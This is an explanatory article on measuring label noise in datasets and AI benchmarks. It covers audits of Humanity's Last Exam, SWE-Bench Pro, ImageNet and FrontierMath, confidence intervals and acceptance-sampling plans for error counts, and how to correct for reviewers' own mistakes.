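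Even optional suggestions may influence reviewers. Volkov's annotators could draw their own boxes around objects, but they saw a model's 20 most likely classes beside each image. In a case study by Volkov and colleagues, annotators looked again at difficult images where OpenAI's GPT-4o had disagreed with them. When they saw the model's answer, they adopted it or added it to their own in about half the cases. Many of these changes were presumably real corrections, but Volkov and colleagues warn that model predictions may influence decisions. If reviewers first record an answer before seeing the model's, the auditor can at least count how often they change their minds and examine those cases separately.

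### Humanity's Last Exam

Nearly 1,000 subject experts contributed questions to Humanity's Last Exam, each with an answer key that serves as the reference label. The organisers kept questions that leading AI models had failed. Since a model also fails when the key is wrong, this filter probably raised the noise rate. Estimates of it vary widely:

| Audit | Questions | What counts against a question | Result |
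|---|---|---|---|
| Organisers' general audit | Random sample of all subjects | Experts dispute it after discussion | 15.4% |
| FutureHouse | Text-only chemistry and biology | Conflict with published evidence | 29% ± 3.7 |
| Organisers' peer review | Biology, chemistry and health | Several reviewers' verdict after the author's reply | about 18% |
| The same peer review | The same | Dissent from any one expert | 25% |

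The general audit had two rounds of 200 questions each. In the first, the student auditors looked for common faults, such as open-ended questions or answers that depended on rounding. The organisers removed or revised similar questions throughout the benchmark, then drew a fresh sample for the second round. Whenever an auditor reported an error, the organisers, the question's author and the auditors discussed it until they agreed. The 15.4% figure can't be a simple share of the second sample, because 15.4% of 200 is 30.8 questions, and the organisers don't explain how they calculated it.

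FutureHouse, a research organisation that builds AI agents for searching scientific literature, looked only at chemistry and biology. It combined automated analysis with human review and counted an answer as faulty if published evidence contradicted it. The organisers responded by having several experts peer-review each question in the subset FutureHouse had proposed and giving authors a chance to reply, which produced the 18% figure. When they counted every question that at least one expert objected to, the figure rose to 25%, which they describe as close to FutureHouse's number and method.

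The decision rule explains about seven of the eleven percentage points of difference between 18% and 29%. The remaining four are about the size of FutureHouse's stated margin of error.

The organisers have a reasonable case for the stricter rule. In several disputes, confirming the answer depended on something only one reviewer knew of, such as a decades-old paper. Some questions come from their author's own experiments, so a literature search may not find the answer. And some outside reviewers looked for the best possible answer when the task was to pick the most plausible of the options given.

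However, an author who replies to criticism has an interest in the outcome, because accepted questions brought co-authorship and the best 50 earned $5,000 each. The organisers promise that every solution is "unambiguous and easily verifiable", and an answer that other experts accept only after its author produces an obscure source hardly fits that description, even if it is correct. If the authors' replies were sound, 18% is the better estimate of the share of wrong answers. The 25% figure is closer to the share of questions that a competent expert would dispute.

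Zhai and colleagues, at Alibaba, checked all 2,500 questions. Outside experts, most with a master's degree or doctorate, first judged the question, the answer and the worked solution separately. Several AI models then attempted each question eight times, and internal experts weighed the outside experts' judgments and the models' results. 668 questions passed unchanged. For faulty questions that looked repairable, two expert teams independently proposed corrections, and a final reviewer chose between them or combined them. In the end, 1,143 questions were revised and 689 remained uncertain.

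Only 27% of the benchmark passed unchanged, but this doesn't mean that the other 73% is wrong. A question needed positive evidence in its favour to pass, so failing to pass doesn't show that it contains an error. The revised group includes questions where only the worked solution had a fault. Zhai and colleagues also limited repairs to five fields in which they could reliably check the result, and placed questions from fields that were harder to verify in the uncertain group. The "uncertain" label on those questions therefore reflects the available reviewers as much as the answers.

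The published scores give a rough estimate of the share of questions with faults that affect scoring. GPT-5.2 gained 38.0 percentage points on text-only questions whose wording or answer had changed, and 9.95 points on all text-only questions. If the whole gain came from the changed questions, they make up 9.95 ÷ 38.0, or about 26%, of text-only questions. The scores of four other models give the same share. The true noise rate could be higher or lower, because the 26% includes repairs to notation as well as wrong answers and misses any errors among the uncertain questions.

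One of the corrections shows how hard such verdicts can be. In speculative decoding, a "draft" model proposes text and a second model accepts or rejects it. The question was what share of proposals is accepted when both are the same model. The original answer was slightly less than 1, because graphics chips introduce small numerical differences between the two calculations. Zhai and colleagues changed it to exactly 1, as the theory predicts. Someone who had measured the rate on real hardware could defend the original answer, and its author might have prevented the change if given a chance to reply.

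The higher scores after the corrections are weaker evidence than they seem that the corrections were right. Both stages used AI models' answers as evidence, and models also proposed repairs. Scores would also rise if the experts sometimes sided with a model that was wrong.

### SWE-Bench Pro

OpenAI's audit of SWE-Bench Pro covered the benchmark's 731 public tasks. An automated filter flagged 286 of them as possibly broken, based on the instructions, the tests and AI models' attempts. The flagged tasks then went through two separate reviews. In one, AI agents inspected the code and ran tests several times, and a researcher read their summaries and made the final decision. In the other, five engineers reviewed each task.

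The agent-assisted review found 200 broken tasks (27.4% of the benchmark), and the engineers found 249 (34.1%). Some tasks had tests that required details missing from the instructions, so correct solutions failed. Others had tests that checked too little, so incomplete solutions passed. The two reviews differed most on this second fault, which the engineers chose as the main problem in 9.4% of all tasks, compared with 4.1% in the agent-assisted review.

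The engineers' count also depends on a decision rule that OpenAI doesn't spell out. "Not broken" was not the most common verdict on any of the 286 flagged tasks, yet the final count leaves out 37 of them. OpenAI must have applied a further criterion, perhaps a minimum severity. Counting all 286 would have given 39.1%.

That near-unanimity may mean that the filter was very accurate, or that the engineers expected to find faults, since they reviewed only suspected tasks and could consult the analysis that had flagged them. Mixing in some unflagged tasks without telling the engineers would have helped to distinguish these explanations, but OpenAI doesn't report doing so.

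Neither review covered the other 445 tasks, so both percentages were calculated as if all of them were sound. If just 5% of them were broken, the engineers' figure would rise from 34.1% to 37.1%. Tests that check too little are a particular worry, because a task that models pass attracts less suspicion than one they keep failing. Reviewing a random sample of the unflagged tasks, and weighting the result by their share of the benchmark, would have accounted for broken tasks among them. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation of the benchmark, which it had made after finding problems in the older SWE-bench Verified.

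### Two relabellings of ImageNet

Two teams have relabelled all of ImageNet's validation images by different methods, which allows a rarer comparison. For both sets of results, Guo counted an original label as wrong if the new annotators did not find its class in the image, including when they found no ImageNet class at all. By this rule, 11.1% of the original labels are wrong according to Volkov's team and 15.7% according to Beyer's. The two teams agree on whether the original label is right for 86% of images.

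With these two error rates, the teams would agree on 77% of images by chance alone, so Cohen's kappa is only about 0.40. The percentages also imply that both teams reject the label for only about 6.4% of images, while Volkov's annotators alone reject another 4.7% and Beyer's raters alone another 9.3%. Fewer than a third of all rejected labels are therefore rejected by both teams. Although the two noise rates are only 4.6 points apart, the two relabellings would give very different lists of corrections for repairing the dataset.

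Several differences in method affect the results. Beyer's team sent only 24,889 images to human raters. They kept the original label for the rest without a human check, because all the models they used to propose labels agreed with it. Those labels could still include mistakes that the models had learned from ImageNet's training data. For animals, the team also counted the original label as a sixth vote alongside the five raters' votes, because it often drew on expert websites. Both choices favour the original labels, so they can't explain why this relabelling has the higher error rate.

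Images without any accepted label better explain the gap between the two rates. Beyer's procedure left 3,163 images, or 6.3%, with no label, perhaps in some cases because raters weren't sure enough to approve a correct one. Volkov's team found no ImageNet class in 3.8% of images. If Guo's rule counts all these images as errors, the difference between 6.3% and 3.8% accounts for 2.5 of the gap's 4.6 points.

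The teams also differed in what they looked for. Volkov and colleagues at first asked annotators for every visible object, but the results depended on how hard each annotator searched. They switched to objects that stand out on first viewing and revised class definitions where the old names did not fit the pictures. One team may therefore accept a label for something small in the background that the other rejects. Volkov and colleagues found that about 12% of the original labels are wrong. Guo derives a slightly lower figure, 11.1%, from the same annotations after setting aside uncertain images and accepting duplicate classes.

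A further 30% of images show several labelled objects, and Guo counts the original label as correct if it names any of them. Under ImageNet's usual scoring, a model that names one of the other objects is still marked wrong. An auditor who also treated those labels as faulty would report an error rate of about 41% from the same annotations.

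## Turning an error count into an estimate or a decision

Suppose an auditor draws 200 mentions from a large dataset by simple random sampling, and reviewers find a wrong label on 14 of them. The estimated noise rate is 14 ÷ 200, or 7%. Another sample of 200 might easily have contained 10 errors or 18, so the auditor should report a range along with the estimate. A team that receives labels in batches can often decide whether to accept each batch without knowing the noise rate precisely.

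### Intervals for 14 errors in 200

Most textbooks teach the Wald interval, which extends 1.96 standard errors to either side of the estimate:

p ± 1.96 × √[p(1 − p) ÷ n]

The number 1.96 comes from the bell curve, in which 95% of values lie within 1.96 standard deviations of the mean. With 14 errors in 200 annotations, the standard error is 1.8 percentage points and the 95% interval runs from 3.5% to 10.5%.

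This formula calculates the standard error from the estimate itself. If a sample happens to contain too few errors, the estimate and the standard error are both too small, so the interval is centered too low and is too narrow to compensate.

The Wilson interval avoids this by working backwards from each possible true rate. If the true rate were 11.4%, samples of 200 would have a standard error of 2.25 points, and a result of 7% would lie exactly 1.96 standard errors below the truth. If the true rate were 4.2%, the standard error would be 1.42 points, and 7% would lie 1.96 standard errors above it. Every rate between these two is compatible with the sample, so the interval runs from 4.2% to 11.4%. With z = 1.96, the formula is

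[p + z² ÷ 2n ± z × √(p(1 − p) ÷ n + z² ÷ 4n²)] ÷ (1 + z² ÷ n)

The Clopper–Pearson interval uses the exact probability of each error count instead of the bell curve. Its lower end is 3.9%, because at that rate a sample of 200 has a 2.5% chance of containing 14 or more errors. Its upper end is 11.5%, where the chance of 14 or fewer errors is also 2.5%.

A fourth method, the Agresti–Coull interval, is easy to calculate by hand. The auditor adds about two errors and two correct labels (1.92 of each) to the sample, then applies the Wald formula.

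| Method | 95% interval for 14 errors in 200 |
|---|---|
| Wald | 3.5% to 10.5% |
| Wilson | 4.2% to 11.4% |
| Agresti–Coull | 4.1% to 11.5% |
| Clopper–Pearson | 3.9% to 11.5% |

Researchers disagree about which interval to use, although almost nobody defends Wald for small samples. Klie and colleagues recommend exact (Clopper–Pearson) intervals. Because error counts are whole numbers, no method can produce intervals that contain the true rate exactly 95% of the time at every rate, so the exact method uses wider intervals to reach at least 95%. Wider intervals mean checking more annotations for the same precision, but Klie and colleagues consider this worthwhile because approximations can be unreliable at extreme rates. Marchesin and Silvello prefer Wilson intervals, which are usually narrower, though they note that these contain the true rate less than 95% of the time at some rates close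 to 0% or 100%.

An AI model's benchmark score is also a proportion, so the same problem arises in estimating its uncertainty. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) recommends Wilson or Bayesian intervals for test sets of fewer than a few hundred questions, because in simulations, intervals based on the bell curve contained the true accuracy less often than they should. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) compares methods by a score that adds an interval's width to a penalty for missing the true value. At 95% confidence, the penalty is 40 times the distance from the true value to the nearest end of the interval. Wilson and a Bayesian method called Jeffreys scored best on yes-or-no data.

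For 14 errors in 200, choosing Wilson over Clopper–Pearson moves each end of the interval by at most a third of a percentage point. The auditor's sampling unit matters far more. If the 200 mentions came from 20 documents and the design effect were 2.8, the effective sample size would be 71 and the Wilson interval would run from 3.0% to 15.4%. All these intervals assume that the reviewers' verdicts are right.

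### Few errors, or none

With no errors in the sample, p and its Wald standard error are both 0, so the interval runs from 0% to 0%. A clean sample of 30 would then imply that the whole dataset is free of errors. With a few errors, the interval can extend below zero. Marchesin and Silvello give an example, chosen from real runs to show the problem, in which 2 of 55 facts were wrong. The Wald interval for the noise rate was −1.2% to 8.4%, which misses the true rate of 10%. The Wilson interval for the same sample runs from 1.0% to 12.3% and includes it.

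What a clean sample does allow follows from a short calculation. If the true noise rate is p, the chance of finding no errors in n independent draws is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives almost exactly

upper limit = 3 ÷ n

If reviewers had found no errors in the 200 mentions, the auditor could use the rule of three to say with 95% confidence that the noise rate is below 1.5%. A dataset of 100,000 mentions could then still contain nearly 1,500 wrong labels. Showing that the rate is below 1% takes 300 mentions without an error, and showing that it is below 0.1% takes 3,000.

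The Wald interval causes the most serious problems when auditors use it to decide when to stop checking. In the procedure that Marchesin and Silvello study, experts check a small batch of facts from a knowledge graph, the auditor recalculates the interval, and they repeat this until the margin of error is five percentage points or less. This saves effort because nobody has to guess the sample size in advance. But a lucky run of correct facts shrinks the Wald interval to almost nothing, so the audit stops while its estimate of accuracy is too high.

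Marchesin and Silvello, in *Binomial Confidence Intervals for Knowledge Graph Accuracy Estimation*, report 1,000 simulated audits of each of two graphs whose true accuracy is known. Each audit checked at least 30 facts, drawn by simple random sampling:

| Graph and true noise rate | Interval | Facts checked, on average | Audits whose interval contained the true rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| YAGO, 1% | Wald | 33 | 20% |
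| YAGO, 1% | Wilson | 40 | 99% |
| NELL, 9% | Wald | 107 | 82% |
| NELL, 9% | Wilson | 116 | 98% |

The "95%" interval does so badly on YAGO because the noise rate is only 1%. At that rate, about three in four random samples of 30 facts contain no error. Each of those audits stops at once with a zero-width interval, which can't contain the true rate. Switching to Wilson adds an average of seven facts per audit on YAGO and nine on NELL, or about eight and ten minutes of an expert's time.

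### Small datasets

The intervals so far assume an infinite dataset. If it contains only 1,000 mentions, the auditor has already checked 200 of them, and only the other 800 are still uncertain. The hypergeometric distribution gives the exact probability of finding each possible number of wrong labels when someone draws 200 items from 1,000 without replacement.

The auditor tries each possible number of wrong labels in the dataset of 1,000 and keeps those that give at least a 2.5% chance of drawing 14 or more wrong labels and at least a 2.5% chance of drawing 14 or fewer. The lowest such number is 42, which gives a 2.7% chance of drawing 14 or more. The highest is 110, which gives a chance just above 2.5% of drawing 14 or fewer. The interval is therefore 42 to 110 wrong labels, or 4.2% to 11.0%, compared with 3.9% to 11.5% for a very large dataset.

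Klie and colleagues recommend this version because they have in mind projects that check annotations in batches of about 1,000. For a batch of that size with a true noise rate of 5%, they calculate a margin of roughly ±4 percentage points with a sample of 100 and ±2.75 points with a sample of 200. With a true rate of 10%, the margins are ±5.5 and ±3.75 points. A sample of 100 is rarely enough for an estimate, because the resulting range of 1% to 9% in the first case covers both an excellent batch and one that most teams would send back.

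### How many annotations to check

Turning the Wald formula around gives the sample size n for a desired margin of error E:

n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) ÷ E²

Although Wald is a poor interval for small samples, this formula is good enough for planning if the expected number of errors isn't tiny. It requires a guess at p, the very rate that the auditor wants to find out. The table shows how much depends on the guess:

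| Expected noise rate | ±5 points | ±2 points | ±1 point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 73 | 457 | 1,825 |
| 7% | 101 | 626 | 2,501 |
| 10% | 139 | 865 | 3,458 |
| 50% | 385 | 2,401 | 9,604 |

Halving the margin of error requires checking four times as many annotations. An auditor who found 14 errors in 200 mentions and wants to know the error rate to within two percentage points has to check another 426. If the sample size is based on too low a guess at the error rate, the interval will be wider than planned. A small pilot sample helps avoid this, as does planning for the highest plausible rate.

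For a small dataset of N items, the auditor can reduce the result:

reduced n = n ÷ [1 + (n − 1) ÷ N]

In a dataset of 1,000 mentions, the required sample falls from 626 to 386. Exact methods require somewhat larger samples. For the 3,380 sentences in the CoNLL-2003 test set, with an expected error rate of 5% and a margin of two percentage points, the formula gives a sample of about 403, while Klie and colleagues calculate 443 using exact probabilities.

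A margin of two percentage points either way is reasonably precise when the error rate is 10%, but too wide to be useful when the rate is 1%. Lower error rates need larger samples to reach the same relative precision. To estimate a rate to within a quarter of its own size, an auditor needs about 550 items at 10%, 820 at 7% and 6,100 at 1%.

Better strata can reduce the cost of an audit. *LLMs as Stratification Signal*, by Marchesin, Ceccarello and Silvello, sorts the facts of a knowledge graph into strata according to the combined predictions of several language models. The resulting strata have different error rates, which stratified sampling needs to be useful. Costs fell by 11% to 54% compared with audits that used no strata or strata based on the graph's structure. Wrong predictions about individual facts don't bias the estimate, because it still comes from annotated samples drawn within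 each stratum.

### WikiSER and a margin of five points

Software engineering research commonly aims for a margin of error of five percentage points at 95% confidence. *Software Entity Recognition with Noise-Robust Learning* (Nguyen, Di and colleagues, 2023) used this target to check WikiSER, a dataset of 1.7 million Wikipedia sentences in which a program labelled 3.4 million mentions of software entities such as "Windows XP". The program found the mentions through Wikipedia's links and sorted them into 12 types, including operating system, library and algorithm, mostly using Wikipedia's categories.

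To meet the target, the researchers sampled 387 sentences, close to the 385 in the table's bottom row. Three of them each labelled a third of the sentences, then they cross-checked the results and discussed the doubtful ones. They compared their labels with the program's and found that 74 of the program's 807 labels were wrong, or 9.17%. They repeated the procedure with 387 sentences from each of two older datasets built from Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers. The error rates were 13.93% for S-NER and 17.79% for SoftNER.

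The five-point margin comes from the calculation behind the 387, which assumes a noise rate of 50%, the worst case. That calculation also concerns the share of sentences that contain an error, whereas Nguyen and colleagues report the share of labels. If the margin for their figures really were five points, the figures would be of little use. WikiSER's rate could be anywhere from 4.2% to 14.2%, S-NER's from 8.9% to 18.9% and SoftNER's from 12.8% to 22.8%, so WikiSER's range would overlap with both of the others.

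For WikiSER, the true margin is much smaller. If the 807 labels were independent, the Wilson interval would run from 7.4% to 11.4%. Errors may cluster within sentences, but each sentence has only about two labels, so even complete dependence within sentences would widen the margin from two percentage points to roughly three.

S-NER has 2,404 labelled entities in 4,646 sentences, or about one for every two sentences, so 387 sentences drawn from the whole dataset would contain only about 200 labels. Finding 28 errors in 201 labels would give exactly 13.93%, with an interval of 9.8% to 19.4%. The difference between S-NER and WikiSER is 4.8 points, with a margin of 5.2. WikiSER may well have the lower noise rate, but chance in sampling could account for the whole difference.

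The advantage over SoftNER is better supported. SoftNER has more than one entity per sentence, but even if the samples carry no more information than one label per sentence, the margin of error is about five points, well below the difference of 8.6 points. Bias in the judging could also have contributed to the difference. Nguyen and colleagues compared their own dataset, WikiSER, with two competitors, presumably knowing which was which, and their ideas about correct labels had shaped WikiSER from the beginning.

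They also compare WikiSER's 9.17% with a figure of 5.38% for CoNLL-2003 and attribute the difference to WikiSER's finer types. But 5.38% is the share of sentences that an earlier team corrected. The 74 wrong labels in WikiSER's sample could be in as many as 74 of the 387 sentences, or 19%. The gap between the two datasets may therefore be considerably larger than it seems.

### Bayesian intervals

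Over many audits, about 95% of 95% confidence intervals contain the true rate, but the formula doesn't give the probability that one particular interval does. An auditor usually runs a single audit and wants to know that probability. Marchesin and Silvello (2025), in *Credible Intervals for Knowledge Graph Accuracy Estimation*, therefore propose Bayesian intervals, which do provide it. To use them, the auditor has to state beforehand how plausible each possible rate is.

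This statement is called the prior, and for a proportion it usually takes the form of a beta distribution with two parameters, a and b. They work like imaginary observations. If the auditor finds x errors in n annotations, the updated distribution has the parameters

a + x and b + n − x

Under a prior with a = b = 1, all noise rates from 0% to 100% are equally plausible. After 14 errors in 200, the parameters are 15 and 187. Cutting off 2.5% of the probability at each end leaves a range of 4.2% to 11.4%, which matches the Wilson interval to one decimal place. An auditor who starts from this prior can say there is a 95% probability that the noise rate is in this range.

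The distribution has a longer tail towards high rates, so cutting equal probability from both ends gives a slightly wider interval than necessary. The highest posterior density interval keeps the most probable rates instead, which makes it the shortest range that contains 95% of the probability. Here it runs from about 4.0% to 11.1%. The reduction in width is tiny for this sample but grows as errors become rarer.

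Auditors with no earlier information commonly use one of three priors, with a and b both equal to 1, ½ or ⅓. The smaller values give more weight to rates near 0% and 100%. Since no single prior gives the shortest interval at every noise rate, Marchesin and Silvello's method, aHPD, calculates all three intervals after each batch and keeps the shortest. In simulated audits at 95% confidence with a target margin of five points, aHPD needed an average of 32 facts on YAGO, compared with 41 for Wilson. On NELL it needed 96 instead of 114, and on DBpedia, which has 15% errors, 182 instead of 190. On a test set with 46% errors there was no difference. The largest reduction they report, 47%, is for YAGO at 99% confidence.

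These comparisons report how many facts were checked and at what cost, but not how often the intervals contained the true rate. If the first 30 facts checked in NELL are all correct, the prior with a = b = ⅓ gives a range for the noise rate of 0% to about 5%. aHPD reports this interval because it is the shortest of the three, but it leaves out NELL's true rate of 9%. With 9% errors, about 6% of random samples of 30 contain none, so this one outcome already produces more misses than the 5% that an auditor might expect in total. This doesn't contradict Bayesian theory, because the 95% holds only if the prior fairly describes what the auditor believed. But that condition is harder to defend when the prior is chosen after seeing which one gives the shortest interval. For a published noise rate, the few extra checks that Wilson requires seem worthwhile.

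A prior can also incorporate earlier accuracy figures. Marchesin and Silvello imagine an auditor of DBpedia who knows that two similar graphs are 80% and 90% accurate and turns these figures into two priors, each given the weight of 100 checked facts. With two-stage sampling, the audit then requires an average of 63 facts instead of 222. But if the earlier figures are wrong, the prior can distort the estimate. TACRED's creators found about 20 errors in 300 instances, while a later team put the noise rate at 23.9%. If an auditor had used the first result as a prior and then found 48 errors in a fresh sample of 200 (24%), the combined estimate would have been 68 ÷ 500, or 13.6%, far below the later figure.

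### Accepting or rejecting a batch

Annotation teams often work in batches so they can retrain annotators or clarify the guidelines before a mistake affects the whole dataset. After each batch, the team has to decide whether the batch is good enough. Acceptance sampling, which Klie and colleagues borrow from industrial quality control, lets the team decide without estimating the noise rate. The American military first used it to inspect deliveries of equipment.

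The team begins by fixing four numbers. The acceptable rate is a noise rate at which a batch should pass, and the unacceptable rate is one at which it should fail. Between them lies the indifference zone, where the team can live with either decision. The producer's risk, α, is the highest tolerable chance of rejecting a batch at the acceptable rate. The consumer's risk, β, is the highest tolerable chance of passing a batch at the unacceptable rate. Klie and colleagues use two sets of values:

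| | Strict | Relaxed |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptable rate | 1% | 2% |
| Unacceptable rate | 3% | 5% |
| Producer's risk | 1% | 5% |
| Consumer's risk | 10% | 20% |

The simplest plan consists of a sample size n and a limit c. Reviewers check n annotations, and the batch passes if they find at most c errors. If X is the number of errors in the sample, the plan has to meet two conditions:

probability of X ≤ c at the acceptable rate ≥ 1 − α

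probability of X ≤ c at the unacceptable rate ≤ β

For a fixed error limit c, a larger sample catches more bad batches but also fails more good ones. The search for the smallest plan therefore starts at c = 0 and raises c by 1 until a sample size meets both conditions. Under the relaxed values and in a very large batch, c = 0 allows a sample of at most 2, because with 3 annotations a batch with 2% errors would fail more than 5% of the time. But catching 80% of batches with 5% errors takes at least 32 annotations, so no sample size works. At c = 7, the sample can have at most 200 annotations but needs at least 204. At c = 8, a sample of 226 meets both conditions.

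Under this plan, the dataset with 14 errors in 200 fails. The reviewers could have stopped at the ninth error, which is enough to fail the dataset. At a noise rate of 7%, they would reach it after about 129 annotations on average. Stopping as soon as the outcome is certain is called curtailment. Stopping on an error tends to make the estimated noise rate too high, so 9 ÷ 129 is a slight overestimate on average. Subtracting one from both numbers, which gives 8 ÷ 128 or 6.3%, removes the bias.

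The chance that a batch which passed is good depends on how common bad batches are, as well as on the two risks. Klie and colleagues blur this when they write that an accepted batch is below the acceptable rate "with a chance of β". Suppose that every batch has a noise rate of either 2% (good) or 5% (bad), and that the plan passes 96% of good batches and 20% of bad ones. If one batch in ten is bad, only about 2% of the batches that pass are bad, but that rises to 65% if nine in ten are bad. A team with poorly trained annotators therefore can't rely on acceptance sampling alone to keep errors out.

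### Double and sequential plans

Double sampling splits the inspection in two, because reviewers can usually identify a very good or very bad batch early. They check a first sample and pass the batch if the number of errors is at or below a lower limit, or fail it if the number exceeds an upper limit. If the count falls between the limits, they check a second sample of the same size and fail the batch if the combined count exceeds the upper limit. Klie and colleagues advise always finishing the first sample, because it gives at least a rough estimate of the noise rate.

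Sequential sampling takes the idea further and allows a decision after every annotation. The usual version for large batches keeps a running score. Under the relaxed values, each error adds

ln(5% ÷ 2%) = 0.916

and each correct label subtracts

ln(98% ÷ 95%) = 0.031

One error therefore counts as much as about 29 correct labels. The batch fails when the score reaches ln[(1 − β) ÷ α], or 2.77, and passes when it falls to ln[β ÷ (1 − α)], or −1.56. A batch passes after 51 annotations if all of them are correct, and fails on the fourth error if that error comes within the first few annotations.

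If a batch's noise rate is inside the indifference zone, the score can stay between the two limits for a long time. Klie and colleagues therefore cap the inspection at the single plan's sample size and, if it gets that far, use that plan's limit c to decide. They also narrow the gap between the two limits so that the inspection tends to end sooner.

### Tests on CoNLL-2003 and IMDB

Klie and colleagues simulated these plans 1,000 times on two datasets whose errors earlier researchers had identified. They counted 6.4% of sentences as wrong in the CoNLL-2003 test portion. The second dataset, IMDB, is a collection of film reviews labelled as positive or negative, and 499 of its 24,799 labels (2.0%) were wrong. The table shows the average number of items reviewers would have to check. For comparison, it includes the sample sizes needed for confidence intervals with a margin of one percentage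 point (strict) or two percentage points (relaxed).

| Method | CoNLL-2003, strict | CoNLL-2003, relaxed | IMDB, strict | IMDB, relaxed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interval, planned for the acceptable rate | 803 | 288 | 992 | 260 |
| Interval, planned for the unacceptable rate | 1,389 | 443 | 1,993 | 501 |
| Single plan | 585 | 278 | 682 | 305 |
| Double plan | 720 | 314 | 758 | 350 |
| Double plan, curtailed | 361 | 185 | 683 | 348 |
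| Sequential plan | 92 | 92 | 627 | 620 |
| Sequential plan, curtailed | 92 | 98 | 462 | 155 |

The plans rejected CoNLL-2003 almost every time, which is correct because its noise rate is above both unacceptable rates. Sequential sampling needed fewer than 100 sentences to do so. Under the strict values, IMDB's noise rate is in the middle of the indifference zone, and the plans sometimes accepted it and sometimes rejected it. Under the relaxed values, its noise rate is almost exactly the acceptable rate, and every plan usually accepted it except the sequential plan without curtailment. That plan also needed 620 reviews on average, about twice as many as the single plan.

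Klie and colleagues summarise the benefit as a sample up to 50% smaller than confidence intervals require. That figure comes from calculations for batches of 1,000, and the results on the two datasets differed from it. On CoNLL-2003 under the relaxed values, the curtailed sequential plan needed 98 sentences instead of 288, or 66% fewer. On IMDB it needed 155 reviews instead of 260, or 40% fewer, while the single plan needed 305, more than confidence intervals did. A team can't count on any particular reduction because it doesn't know the noise rate in advance.

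The published sample sizes may be larger than necessary. For a dataset as large as IMDB, the search above gives about 226 reviews with the relaxed values, but the table lists 305. The same search gives 305 if the consumer's risk is 10% instead of 20%, and it gives the strict plan's 682 if the risk is 5% instead of 10%. Klie and colleagues apparently ran these tests with half the risk they state. If so, single plans compare better with confidence intervals than they do in the table.

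A team can't use an acceptance sampling plan's accept-or-reject verdict to compare two datasets or to work out how far label noise distorts a model's score. Both need an estimate of the error rate with an interval. Klie and colleagues advise reporting the error rate of the final version of a dataset that others will rely on. Acceptance sampling is most useful earlier, while annotators are still working and the team can return a rejected batch to them.

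## Correcting for the mistakes of the re-checkers

A confidence interval accounts for sampling error but assumes that every reviewer's verdict is correct. If reviewers overlook errors or reject correct labels, a larger sample makes the estimate more precise without correcting for those mistakes. FrontierMath, a benchmark of several hundred very hard mathematics problems, suggests how far off the estimate can be.

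Expert mathematicians had peer-reviewed every problem in the FrontierMath benchmark by the time the research organisation Epoch AI announced it in November 2024. In *FrontierMath*, Besiroglu, Glazer and Falkman Olsson (2024) reported that second reviews of a random subsample had found errors in about 1 in 20 problems. In *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today’s models* (2025), Epoch AI gave the original estimate as 7% and assumed 10% to be cautious. At the time, it knew of uncorrected errors in only 2% of the problems.

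In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* announced that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems, and that a thorough human review would follow. The changelog in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* lists the outcome in June as 135 problems corrected and 12 removed, a total of 147 out of 350, or 42%.

### Why the first estimate was so low

Sampling error can't explain the gap. The 2024 announcement gives no sample size, but if 42% of the problems were faulty, even a sample of only 20 would have less than a one in 3,000 chance of containing at most one faulty problem. Epoch AI also added an expansion set of exceptionally difficult problems after 2024, but these were not the main source of errors. The audit changed or removed 19 of the 50 problems in the expansion set (38%) and 128 of the other 300 (43%).

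A stricter standard may explain part of it. In 2025, Epoch AI counted a problem as erroneous if it had a fatal ambiguity or a fault in the answer key or the script that checks answers. *The Epoch Brief* (2026) describes the errors found in the June audit as "small but critical", which could include ambiguities that an earlier reviewer would have let pass. Models' scores rose across the board after the corrections, which is evidence that the changes were more than cosmetic. This evidence is weaker than it seems because, as with the corrections to Humanity's Last Exam, AI models had helped to choose which problems to fix.

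That leaves errors that the first reviewers missed. If they applied the same standard as the later audit, they found only one error in six to eight. Even if we count only the third of problems flagged in May, they found about one in five to seven. That rate is low but believable. A typical problem takes a specialist hours or days, and a reviewer who reads through the author's solution can easily make the same mistake. By 2026, AI models could solve most of the problems, so the auditors could compare the answer key with independent answers.

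Missed errors are therefore probably the largest part of the explanation, but nobody can say how large, because Epoch AI did not publish a test of how many known errors its reviewers would find.

### From the observed rate to the true one

Two numbers describe such a test. Reviewer sensitivity, Se, is the share of truly wrong labels that a reviewer marks as wrong. Reviewer specificity, Sp, is the share of truly correct labels that the reviewer does not mark as wrong.

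Let π be the true noise rate. Wrong labels make up a share π of the dataset, and the reviewer rejects a share Se of them. Correct labels make up the other 1 − π, and the reviewer rejects a share 1 − Sp of those by mistake. The observed rate q is the sum of the two:

q = Se·π + (1 − Sp)(1 − π)

Multiplying this out gives q = (Se + Sp − 1)π + (1 − Sp), and solving for π gives

π = (q + Sp − 1) ÷ (Se + Sp − 1)

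This is the Rogan–Gladen estimate, published in 1978 to correct disease rates for errors in the tests. It has come back into use for AI models that grade other models' answers, and *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives it in the same way.

If reviewers find errors in 5% of labels, miss half of all errors (Se = 0.5) and never reject a correct label (Sp = 1), the true error rate is 0.05 ÷ 0.5, or 10%. Doubling FrontierMath's error rate from 1 in 20 to a cautious 10% therefore amounts to assuming that its reviewers missed half of the errors.

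If reviewers reject 7% of labels, as in the audit with 14 errors in 200, and Se = 0.8 and Sp = 0.98, the estimate is (0.07 − 0.02) ÷ 0.78, or 6.4%. The corrected rate is lower than the observed one even though these reviewers miss a fifth of all errors.

### False alarms at low noise rates

The reason is that correct labels greatly outnumber wrong ones, so even a small false-alarm rate produces many false alarms. The table shows what the same reviewers would report for 1,000 labels:

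| True noise rate | Errors found | Errors missed | False alarms | Observed rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 8 | 2 | 20 | 2.8% |
| 5% | 40 | 10 | 19 | 5.9% |
| 20% | 160 | 40 | 16 | 17.6% |
| 40% | 320 | 80 | 12 | 33.2% |

At a true noise rate of 1%, most of the rejected labels are correct, and the audit's estimate is nearly three times the true rate. For these reviewers, missed errors and false alarms cancel out at a true rate of about 9%. The audit overestimates noise below that rate and underestimates it above. Auditors of a clean dataset should therefore prioritize specificity, for example by having someone confirm each rejection.

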